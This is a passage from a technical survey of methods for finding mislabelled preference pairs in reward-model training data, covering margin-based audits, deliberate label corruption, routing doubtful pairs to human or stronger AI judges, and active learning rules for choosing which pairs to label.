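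The ten models also provide an estimate of uncertainty, but it is of little use for finding mistakes. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by average margin, the standard deviation across models was steady in the middle groups and higher at both ends. They suggest that the models disagree more on large errors and very strong preferences.

A simpler explanation is that the models order the pairs alike but use slightly different scales. The standard deviation is 0.75 for the study-tips pair, or 13% of its average margin, and 0.99 for a pair in the paper with an average margin of 9.16, or 11%. If the scales differed by about that much, large margins of either sign would vary most between models. For the study-tips pair, zero is almost eight standard deviations from the average, so the models clearly agree on its order. An auditor who sorted pairs by standard deviation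 alone would pick out those whose order is clearest, whether they were labelled correctly or not.

### Retraining on suspect labels

Wang and colleagues next divided the training set into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest-margin groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining groups gave much better models, although the group with the highest margins did not give the best one. Training loss on that group fell quickly while validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned superficial patterns.

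They then flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again. Validation accuracy improved a great deal, and they concluded that the margin had identified incorrect labels.

However, both results could appear in a dataset with no mistakes, because some labellers sincerely prefer the lower-scored response. A model trained only on these dissenting labels learns roughly the opposite of what most people prefer, so it does worse than chance. Flipping the labels makes them match the majority opinion, and accuracy recovers. The retraining experiments therefore show that the margin finds labels that go against the general pattern, but not that those labels are mistakes.

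The results also depend on the choice of test labels. In runs on the full training set, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with versions that flipped the suspect labels or softened them by training towards a probability below 1. On the original validation labels, the ordinary model did better than the corrected ones until its accuracy declined late in training. The corrected models were steadier and did better overall when the comparison also included GPT-4's labels and the subset where the two sets of labels matched. Wang and colleagues take the ordinary model's lead on the original labels as a sign that it had fitted the noise, but it might equally have learned real preferences that GPT-4's labels do not reflect.

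Flipping flagged labels can also add errors. If an audit flags 100 labels and only 30 are wrong, flipping them all leaves 70 wrong. Flipping reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removing them never adds an error, but it discards the correct ones. This is a reason to have a person check suspect labels first, as RLTHF does.

### Judging labels with a model trained on them

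A reward model is poor at detecting errors in the labels it was trained on. Training raises the signed margin of every pair, and the pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking have the largest weights in the loss. Suppose someone recorded B as the better answer to the egg question by mistake. A model that had never seen the pair might give it a signed margin of −1, but after several passes over the data the margin might be +0.5. The audit would then miss the mistake because the model has memorised the wrong label.

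How much a reward model memorises its training labels depends partly on the number of passes over the data. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, accuracy on the training and validation sets rose together during the first pass, but in later passes it kept rising only on the training set. They used a single pass, which limits memorisation, and a quarter of the training pairs still had negative margins, so the models had not memorised every label.

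Cross-fitting avoids the problem more reliably. The auditor splits the dataset into, say, five folds, trains a reward model on four and uses it to score the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every pair a margin from a model that never saw its label. An ensemble of ten models per fold requires 50 training runs. All pairs from the same prompt must go in the same fold, since a model trained on some of them could learn about the rest.

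Cross-fitting removes the influence of a pair's own label, but it doesn't remove the influence of errors that recur across the dataset. If labellers consistently favour longer answers regardless of quality, the models for all five folds will learn the same bias.

A reward model trained on other data may not have the same tendency. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward model on four preference datasets. One method, following Wang and colleagues, averaged the margins of eight models trained on the dataset itself and treated a fixed share of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. The other used six public reward models and treated a pair as mislabelled if more than half of them ranked it the other way. Yeh and Li then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored its responses with another reward model.

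| Treatment of suspect labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Models trained on the dataset, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the dataset, labels flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outside committee, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outside committee, labels flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

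Removing the pairs that the outside committee contradicted gave the highest score on all four datasets. Using models trained on the dataset itself to choose which pairs to remove helped little, even though Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. Flipping the flagged labels was worse than removing the pairs in seven of the eight comparisons, as one would expect if many of those labels were correct.

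These scores are only indirect evidence about mislabelling. They came from a reward model, so the committee may have done well partly by keeping pairs that matched that model's preferences. The majority rule removes every pair that all six members contradicted, along with others. Removing only the unanimous pairs scored 3.27 on PKU-SafeRLHF, far below no cleaning. Discarding fewer and more certain mistakes should not lower the score that much, so the scores must reflect more than the number of errors removed.

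### Margins after deliberate corruption

Swapping labels on purpose allows a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows how many were changed. Wu first showed that people can overlook swaps in their own choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and, on some trials, had to justify their choice. In 200 of these trials, the page displayed their rejected response as their choice, and 91% of the time they did not object. An auditor who shows labellers their recorded choice and asks them to confirm it would therefore miss many reversals. Asking them to choose again without seeing the old label is a better check.

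Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) as reward models on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%. Its average signed margin fell much faster. According to a fitted curve, the margin halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

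The difference follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer one response, which corresponds to a margin of 2. If 20% of all labels are swapped at random, that response wins 73% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12), and the margin that fits the data falls to about 1. The margin keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, so a reward model with enough data would still order the pair correctly.

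This means that mislabelled pairs make the margin less useful for finding them. In Wu's experiments, the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero with 50% of the labels swapped, while confident errors did not become more common. If the same happened to margins on the training data, a fixed rule such as "re-check every label with a signed margin below −2" would flag a smaller share of the mistakes as their number grew.

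A low average margin is not a reliable warning either, because it could also mean the dataset contains many near-ties. Wu found statistical tests that detect swapped labels even when only 10% of the labels are swapped, but they require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

The effect also depends on which pairs are swapped. Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the highest margins in one condition and the 30% with the lowest in another. Swapping the low-margin pairs left the models almost unable to order responses, while swapping the high-margin pairs left that ability largely intact. Compared with a DeBERTa model trained on the original labels, one trained with the low-margin pairs swapped reversed the order of 40% of test pairs. The figure was 23% with the high-margin pairs swapped and about 20% with random swaps at the same rate.

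Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The result is still surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair has the largest weight in the loss. It needs replication on larger models and other datasets. If it holds, the most damaging labelling errors are on close pairs, where the margin gives almost no evidence of an error.

Models trained with more swapped labels also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, and the rank correlation between length and score was 0.39. An audit using such a model would tend to flag pairs in which the labeller preferred the shorter response. For example, if a labeller in a hurry sincerely chose "Eleven minutes." over the fuller answer about eggs, that label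 would look more suspicious as the other labels got worse.

### The cost of catching nearly every flip

Simulations can also show how many correct labels an audit flags by mistake. Luo and colleagues generated preferences from a linear reward and reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs whose true margin was above a certain size. These clear-cut flips, such as a careless click on an easy pair, should be the easiest to find. They compared four detectors, all of which fit a reward while looking for labels that contradict it:

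- Trimmed regression discards the labels that fit the model worst.
- A mean-shift model gives each pair an adjustable offset to its margin and flags the pairs that need one.
- PLC-DPO estimates from the margin whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or tied.
- RW-DPO, their own method, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1 and flags those below 1.

RW-DPO keeps a label's weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. A weight of 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. The method alternates between updating the weights and refitting the model.

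The table shows the results when the true margin of every flipped pair was at least 3.5. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were flipped. The last column applies the reported rates to 10,000 pairs with 750 flips.

| Detector | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Labels flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed regression | 94% | 0.4% | 0.95 | about 740 |
| Mean-shift model | 99% | 34.5% | 0.19 | about 3,930 |
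| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15.1% | 0.35 | about 2,140 |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 0.91 | about 790 |

The mean-shift model and PLC-DPO found 95% to 100% of the flipped labels at every margin threshold that Luo and colleagues tried, but only 18% to 37% of the labels they flagged were actually flipped. Reversing every flagged label would therefore have made the dataset worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO, which adjusts each label's influence without deciding whether the label is flipped, so Luo and colleagues had to derive its flags from its probabilities.

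The two precise detectors, trimmed regression and RW-DPO, were less successful when the flips were less obvious. With a minimum true margin of 1.5, trimmed regression found 73% of the flips and RW-DPO found 70%, both with precision just above 80%. With a stricter setting that counts only complete reversals, RW-DPO's precision was about 98% or higher at every margin threshold. But it found only 27% of the flips with margins of at least 1.5, and 85% of those with margins of at least 4.5.

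These simulations favour the detectors because the reward is exactly linear and each detector's settings could be tuned on labels known to be correct. Luo and colleagues also tested RW-DPO with implicit margins on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, some with randomly flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
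|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 0.50 |

Flagging labels at random would give a precision equal to the flip rate, so using the margin roughly doubled the precision. But RW-DPO missed more than two thirds of the flips, and at least half of its flags were on labels nobody had flipped. Some of those labels may have been wrong in the original dataset, so the true precision is probably a little higher. *RE-PO* (2025) describes such a case in UltraFeedback. The prompt asked for a single number to classify a text, and the response labelled as better gave the correct number, then added a long series of irrelevant and often incorrect examples. The paper's model estimated a probability of about 4% that the label was right.

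The experiment also shows that a better language model is weak evidence of a successful audit. Models trained on flipped labels with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO won an average of 54.1% and 54.0% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, depending on the flip rate, while PLC-DPO's correction fell on them no more often than chance. The two methods did almost equally well although only RW-DPO was finding the flips, and both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than correcting mistakes.

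### Errors that leave no negative margin

Using margins to find wrong labels relies on most labels being right and the mistakes being scattered. If labellers make the same mistake often enough, the reward model learns it as a preference, and its margins then contradict the correct labels. For example, if most labellers consistently choose confident answers over accurate ones, the audit would flag labels from the few who checked the facts.

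Luo and colleagues simulated biased labelling by making flips more likely on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the estimated and true reward weights, which is zero when the model weighs every feature correctly. With 10% of labels flipped and skewed features, RW-DPO reduced the angle only from 16 degrees under DPO to 14, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were correct. With 40% flipped, the angle was about 58 degrees or more for every method. Once the bias has shifted the model's margins in the wrong direction, a method that starts from those margins can correct little of the error.

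The opposite failure is to treat a consistent opinion as a mistake. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare crystals by their electronic structure, then checked the experts' choices against a numerical score written by researchers. The choices contradicted the score 21% of the time, but a statistical model estimated that only about 5% of the labels were reversed. If both figures are right, at most about a quarter of the contradictions were mistakes.

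The experts had a shared criterion that the score did not capture. If two experts followed the score and made independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, they would disagree with each other on a share of pairs equal to

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

If two experts each err independently on 20% of pairs, they should disagree on 32% of them. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, and 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts disagreed less often than independent errors would predict. Hard comparisons could produce some of that agreement, since several people may make the same error on them. Okabe and colleagues still found more agreement than independent errors would explain after accounting for difficulty. Their score was a fixed formula rather than a trained reward model, but an auditor could apply the same test to labels that a reward model contradicts.

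Minority opinions in ordinary preference data are at particular risk of being treated as mistakes. Suppose that 5% of labellers want short answers and the rest want full ones. When the two conflict, a well-calibrated model gives the minority's choices a signed margin of −2.9. With e = 10%, the Bayes formula gives each of their labels a 68% chance of being a mistake. That may be the right average over all labels with that margin, but it is wrong for this group, whose labels are all sincere. An audit that flips every label with a margin below −2.2 would remove the group's preference from the dataset.

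If the dataset records who gave each label, an auditor can look for different patterns in random mistakes and minority opinions. Careless clicks should be spread over many labellers and topics. If the flags are concentrated on a few people who keep making the same kind of choice, the auditor should find out what those people wanted before changing any of their labels.

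## Sending doubtful pairs to a person or a stronger judge

Checking a doubtful label requires a more reliable judge, either a person or a stronger AI model, and such judges are expensive. Routing limits how often they are used. A cheaper model labels every pair, and the judge decides only the doubtful ones, which are picked out by a threshold on the margin or on an uncertainty estimate.

### What a second judge adds

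Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 pairs and gets 830 right. The developer sets a threshold on the absolute margin, and 200 pairs fall below it. The reward model is right on 110 of these and on 720 of the other 800. Two judges are available, and each costs $0.50 per pair.

| | Reward model | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 83% | 88% | 83% |
| Accuracy on the 200 doubtful pairs | 55% | 55% | 80% |
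| Accuracy on the other 800 pairs | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy if the judge decides the doubtful pairs | | 83% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy if the judge decides 200 random pairs | | 84% | 83% |

Judge X is better than the reward model on average but adds nothing on the doubtful pairs. Judge Y is no better on average but raises overall accuracy by five points. The gain from routing is

share of pairs sent × (judge's accuracy on those pairs − reward model's accuracy on those pairs)

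For Judge Y this is 0.2 × 25 = 5 points, or 50 more correct labels for $100, which is $2 per additional correct label. Paying Judge X to label everything would also bring accuracy to 88%, but each additional correct label would cost $10. If the developer can afford only 200 labels from Judge X, picking the pairs at random is better than picking the doubtful ones.

Sending doubtful pairs to a judge may help little if most of them are near-ties, because no judge can predict people's choices on those. It works better when the reward model is unsure because it lacks knowledge that the judge has.

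The net gain also combines corrections with new errors. Judge Y might correct 70 of the reward model's 90 errors on the doubtful pairs and overturn 20 correct labels. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of items where a second judge could correct an error the "opportunity" and the share where it could introduce one the "risk". They measured both on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual claims, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. On 12.7% of the questions, a committee of three people was right and the AI model Sonnet was wrong, while on 15.5% the reverse was true. A router that always picked the right source would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

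No practical router came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing policy for each combination, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. These were not preference pairs, but the result shows that routing can fail even when people and models make different mistakes. The confidence signal must also separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers, and Sonnet's stated confidence did so with an AUROC of only 0.73.

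### Finding an AI labeller's mistakes

The best-known claim for routing preference pairs to people comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. They report matching a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels. The method works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, labels every pair, using a description of the task and the user's criteria.
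2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, computes the signed margin of every training pair, and sorts the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest.
3. The sorted curve falls steeply at first, flattens out, and falls steeply again at the end. The method uses the curve's slope to find the two bends. Pairs before the first bend, the "elbow", have large positive margins, and their AI labels are mostly right. Pairs after the second bend, the "knee", have the least reliable labels.
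4. The method flips the most negative pairs without asking anyone. If the margin at the elbow is 3, it flips pairs below −3. People then label a batch of pairs starting from that point.
5. The next training set combines the human labels with AI labels from the more reliable part of the curve. The developer trains a new reward model on it, and the process repeats from the sorting step.

Automatically flipping labels is plausible if the AI labeller makes many errors. If a quarter of its labels are wrong, the Bayes formula in the previous section gives an 87% chance that a label with a margin of −3 is reversed. But the formula assumes a calibrated reward model, and this one was trained on the same labels it is being used to check.

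Two settings control the training set. The back-off ratio determines how many AI-labelled pairs near the knee the developer leaves out. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds. The amplification ratio determines how often each human label is repeated, normally four times, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones.

Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. After six rounds, people had labelled 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, test accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels.

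Adding the same number of human labels at random helped much less. Xu and colleagues report that each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much under RLTHF as under random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random labels raised accuracy by about one point on HH-RLHF and two points on TL;DR.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the pairs were chosen. The random baseline mixes human labels with GPT-4o's labels for the remaining pairs, apparently without repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful AI labels. An ablation that started from GPT-4o mini's labels shows how much those two steps matter. The figures are test accuracies after five rounds.

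| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without amplification and back-off, human labels on the pairs chosen by margin raised accuracy by only about one point, roughly as much as labels on random pairs did in the main experiment. The full method clearly works better than adding labels on random pairs in the ordinary way. It is less clear that the margin picks better pairs, because repetition and a cleaner training set might also make labels on random pairs much more effective.

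### Whose labels counted as human

Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers for these experiments from the existing datasets and collected no new labels. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label to which it gave a negative margin. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all experiments.

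They did this because human errors tend to fall among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the original labels would penalise the method unfairly. But a developer who uses RLTHF with real people will face the same problem. People will make mistakes or disagree on many of the pairs they are sent, and the method will repeat each answer four times.

The flipping also removes sincere minority choices along with mistakes, which makes the target easier for a second reward model to learn. Xu and colleagues reached 91.8% accuracy by training on the fully relabelled HH-RLHF dataset, although Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed with each other on only 63% of pairs. The 6% is therefore the share of labels needed to recover preferences that a reward model has already made more consistent. Reproducing people's actual choices could take many more labels.

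To test the flipping, Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives each version's win rate against the same model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
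| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row is the fully human baseline that RLTHF is said to outperform. Xu and colleagues take this baseline's lead over the original labels as a sign that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. Flipping may have done so, but as with RW-DPO, a better language model is weak evidence that mistakes were corrected. RLTHF also beats the original human labels, but its "human" answers had gone through the same flipping, so this comparison doesn't test 6% real human labels against 100%.

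### Asking a stronger model during training

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, route pairs by epistemic uncertainty instead of margin. Their second judge is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. It is far more accurate than a small reward model on hard pairs, but too slow to judge every pair during reinforcement learning.

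Their cheap model reads both responses together and outputs a single number g, an estimate of the margin. This avoids the arbitrary constants that make the uncertainty of separate scores hard to interpret. The uncertainty estimate comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which limits how much the network can distort distances between inputs, so that unfamiliar pairs stay far from familiar ones. The last layer turns each pair into 4,096 features φ. After training, one more pass over the data computes their covariance matrix Σ, much as for the Bayesian linear head described earlier. The uncertainty is

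u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

with λ set to 10. It is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and larger for others. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides the pair. Otherwise the model's own estimate, g/u, stands. A familiar pair with a margin near zero therefore stays with the cheap model. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue that a judge can do little about uncertainty in human preferences themselves but may well know more about unfamiliar material.

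They trained the weaker model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench. As a baseline, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy when the judge decided 42.5% of the pairs.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 95.8% | 73.8% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 98.3% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
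| Random pairs sent | 95.5% | 77.5% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 95.5% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 92.3% |

In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-R1 resembled Judge Y. It was no better than the cheap model on average, but routing the uncertain pairs to it beat using either model alone. On safety, it was more like Judge X. It was better than the cheap model on average, but its advantage was not concentrated on the uncertain pairs, and random routing did better than routing by uncertainty.

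The advantage was larger on RM-Bench, which is designed to expose models that reward style over substance. With 44.1% of pairs sent, accuracy was 81.9% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the advantage of sending them instead of random pairs is smaller at equal time than at equal numbers of calls. On RewardBench, sending 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. That is an advantage of about 1.5 points, compared with about 2.5 at equal numbers of calls.

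Xu, Lu and colleagues then used the router for reinforcement learning on about 19,500 prompts. The language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the router compared every pair to work out which responses to reinforce. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained models won the following shares of comparisons against an older GPT-4.

| Approximate share of pairs sent | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
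|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Uncertainty routing was ahead at every threshold, and also on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. But the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction, so no single difference is convincing. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty finds pairs on which a stronger judge helps, but weak evidence that sending them to that judge makes the trained language model better.

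### Using known errors to find more pairs

A reward model's mistakes on similar pairs can be a reason to doubt a pair, as can its score on the pair itself. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to build the dataset of 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork models, combining people, language models and reward models in two stages.

In the first stage, people carefully labelled a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. A reward model trained on the silver set then scored the gold pairs. For each gold pair, let p be the probability that the model gave to the response people preferred. The method retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool, and their number depended on p:

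- 8 pairs if p was 0.5 or less, meaning that the model had the order wrong
- 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, if it had the order right

A correct prediction at p = 0.73 led to three new pairs, while a correct prediction at p = 0.95 led to one. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The stage ran for eight rounds.

For human labelling, Liu, Zeng and colleagues instead gave priority to pairs that a language model had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and they discarded pairs whose order an annotator could not determine. So the reward model's errors guided mainly the work of the AI labellers.

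The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs that already had labels. A pair could stay in the dataset without further checks if the best reward model agreed with its label; otherwise, language models judged it again. A separate filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the gold set and with either the best reward model or the language models.

In the ablations, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points in the first round, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using their unaided labels. After eight rounds, the score was 79.0 with human-guided filtering and 74.2 with filtering by only the reward model and language models.

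The tools and guidelines given to human annotators mattered even more. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, language models and guidelines for each pair, the gain was 3.2 points. A person is therefore not automatically the better judge. On objective pairs in the gold set, people working without AI tools reproduced 81% of the original labels, while language models guided by human examples reproduced 93%. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the language models, because the original annotators also had AI help.

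AI help can also make people worse at correcting the AI, which is the task that routing gives them. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions Sonnet got wrong, committees without help answered 36.7% correctly, while those who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet answered 20.6% correctly. The conditions were not randomly assigned, so other differences may have contributed.

The Skywork ablations support careful human labelling and giving AI labellers human examples, but none of them tests whether retrieving pairs based on the reward model's errors works better than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

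### Predicting the value of a human label

The routers described so far use some form of doubt to pick the pairs worth sending to a person or a stronger judge. *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues (2025) tries to predict the benefit of human labels directly. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method considers many ways of dividing a set of pairs between human and AI labellers, predicts how well a reward model trained on each mixture would perform, and uses those predictions to help choose a division.

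Unlike a margin threshold, this method evaluates the whole mixture, so a human label can lose value if others already provide the same information. It also doesn't need the margin, although a developer could include it among the predictor's inputs. The experiments covered training reward models and using them to pick the best of several responses. Whether the chosen mixtures also help when training a language model with DPO or reinforcement learning is an open question.

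### Errors that no one checks

A router never sends on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong with confidence. In the first example, 80 of the reward model's 170 errors are among the 800 pairs above the threshold, so even a perfect judge of the doubtful pairs could not raise accuracy above 92%.

Results on RM-Bench give a rough idea of the problem's size. Its hard pairs set a correct but plain response against a wrong one with a more appealing style. The reward model of Xu, Lu and colleagues ordered only 44.9% of these correctly, worse than chance. When the router sent 44.1% of all the benchmark's pairs to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the hard ones rose to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%. The two results can differ only on pairs that the router did not send. So on at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the reward model was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 would have been right, and the uncertainty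 estimate was too low to trigger a call.

The same can happen when a router checks existing labels. The first reward model in *RLTHF* learns any consistent bias in GPT-4o's labels, so the pairs affected by that bias get large positive margins and enter the next training set as reliable. People check fewer than 0.1% of pairs from this part of the curve, or at most about 160 in HH-RLHF. That is enough to reveal that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but a bias affecting one pair in 50 would appear only about three times among the checked pairs.

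Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured this kind of error by asking people to judge random samples of the pairs whose labels their filter had kept or flipped. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When the best reward model filtered the pairs alone, people agreed with only 78% of the kept labels. Some of the remaining disagreement must reflect sincere differences of opinion, but the kept labels, which had looked safe, were less accurate than the flipped ones.

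Lowering the threshold to catch confident errors takes many extra judgements and can do harm. If the developer in the first example also sent the other 800 pairs to Judge Y, accuracy on them would fall from 90% to 84%. Judge X would raise it to 96%, although it was no help with the doubtful pairs. A developer can discover how a judge would affect the confidently labelled pairs only by having someone reliable check a random sample of them.

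The retrieval rule in Skywork-Reward-V2 can use what the check finds. For each gold pair that the model gets wrong, the rule retrieves eight similar pairs, however confident the model was, so one known error can expose others that a margin threshold would miss. But the rule can only find errors that resemble those in the gold set. Because that set favours objective and uncontroversial questions, the rule will probably miss confident errors about matters of taste.

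## Choosing which pairs to label when training a reward model

Routing only works once a reward model can label most pairs well. A developer still training that model usually has a large pool of unlabeled prompts and responses, and enough money to label a small part of it. In active learning, the developer uses the partly trained model to help choose which part.

The work proceeds in rounds:

1. People label a small first batch, often a random one, and the developer trains a reward model on it.
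2. An acquisition rule scores every pair still in the pool.
3. People label the pairs with the highest scores.
4. The developer adds those pairs to the training set, retrains the model and returns to step 2 until the money runs out.

Melo and colleagues started with 320 labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and added 320 more in each round, until they had labelled about 24,000 pairs from a pool of about 93,000. They retrained the model from scratch every round so that one round's choices depended less on the last round's model. Retraining after every label would keep the scores up to date, but it would take 320 training runs per batch, and labellers normally work in parallel.

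Researchers can test a selection rule without collecting new labels by using a dataset that people have already labelled. They hide the labels and reveal one only when the rule picks that pair. They then compare the result with training the same model on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. If a rule needs 10,000 labels to reach the quality that random selection reaches with 15,000, it saves a third of the labels.

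### What each rule would pick

Liu and colleagues divide acquisition rules into two groups. Design-based rules select a set of comparisons with a large information matrix, while uncertainty-based rules score each candidate by the current model's uncertainty about it. The invented pool below shows how much the rules' choices can differ. For each pair, half of an ensemble predicts the first probability and the other half predicts the second.

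| Pair | Probabilities | Average margin | Entropy (bits) | Spread of probabilities | BALD (bits) | Design gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two egg answers that differ only in punctuation | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A full egg answer and a quick one | 0.30, 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Two soup recipes | 0.60, 0.98 | 2.15 | 0.741 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two tenancy agreements | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.934 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
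| A polite answer and an insult | 0.97, 0.99 | 4.04 | 0.141 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The entropy is calculated from the average probability, and the spread is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. The design gain, p(1 − p)s², is the proportional increase in the determinant of the information matrix from one more label. Here s is the standard error, with assumed values of 0.1, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 0.8. It depends on how well earlier labels covered each pair's features.

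The smallest-margin and highest-entropy rules both pick the punctuation pair, which would teach the model almost nothing. Ensemble disagreement picks the full and quick egg answers, where the ensemble's probabilities are furthest apart. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based rule. One early example they cite is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning control tasks from human comparisons.

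BALD picks the soup recipes, although the spread there is slightly smaller. Half of the ensemble assigns one soup recipe a probability close to 1 of being preferred, so a label favoring the other would be strong evidence against those members. On the egg pair, every member assigns a substantial probability to either label, so neither would give much evidence about which members are right.

D-optimal design picks the tenancy agreements because the earlier labels included nothing similar, which makes the design gain large. The ensemble's members give similar predictions for them, but perhaps only because they all start from the same pretrained model. Selecting for the largest absolute margin would pick the polite answer and the insult. That rule has had some use in reward modelling, on the reasoning that the model mainly needs to recognise the best responses.

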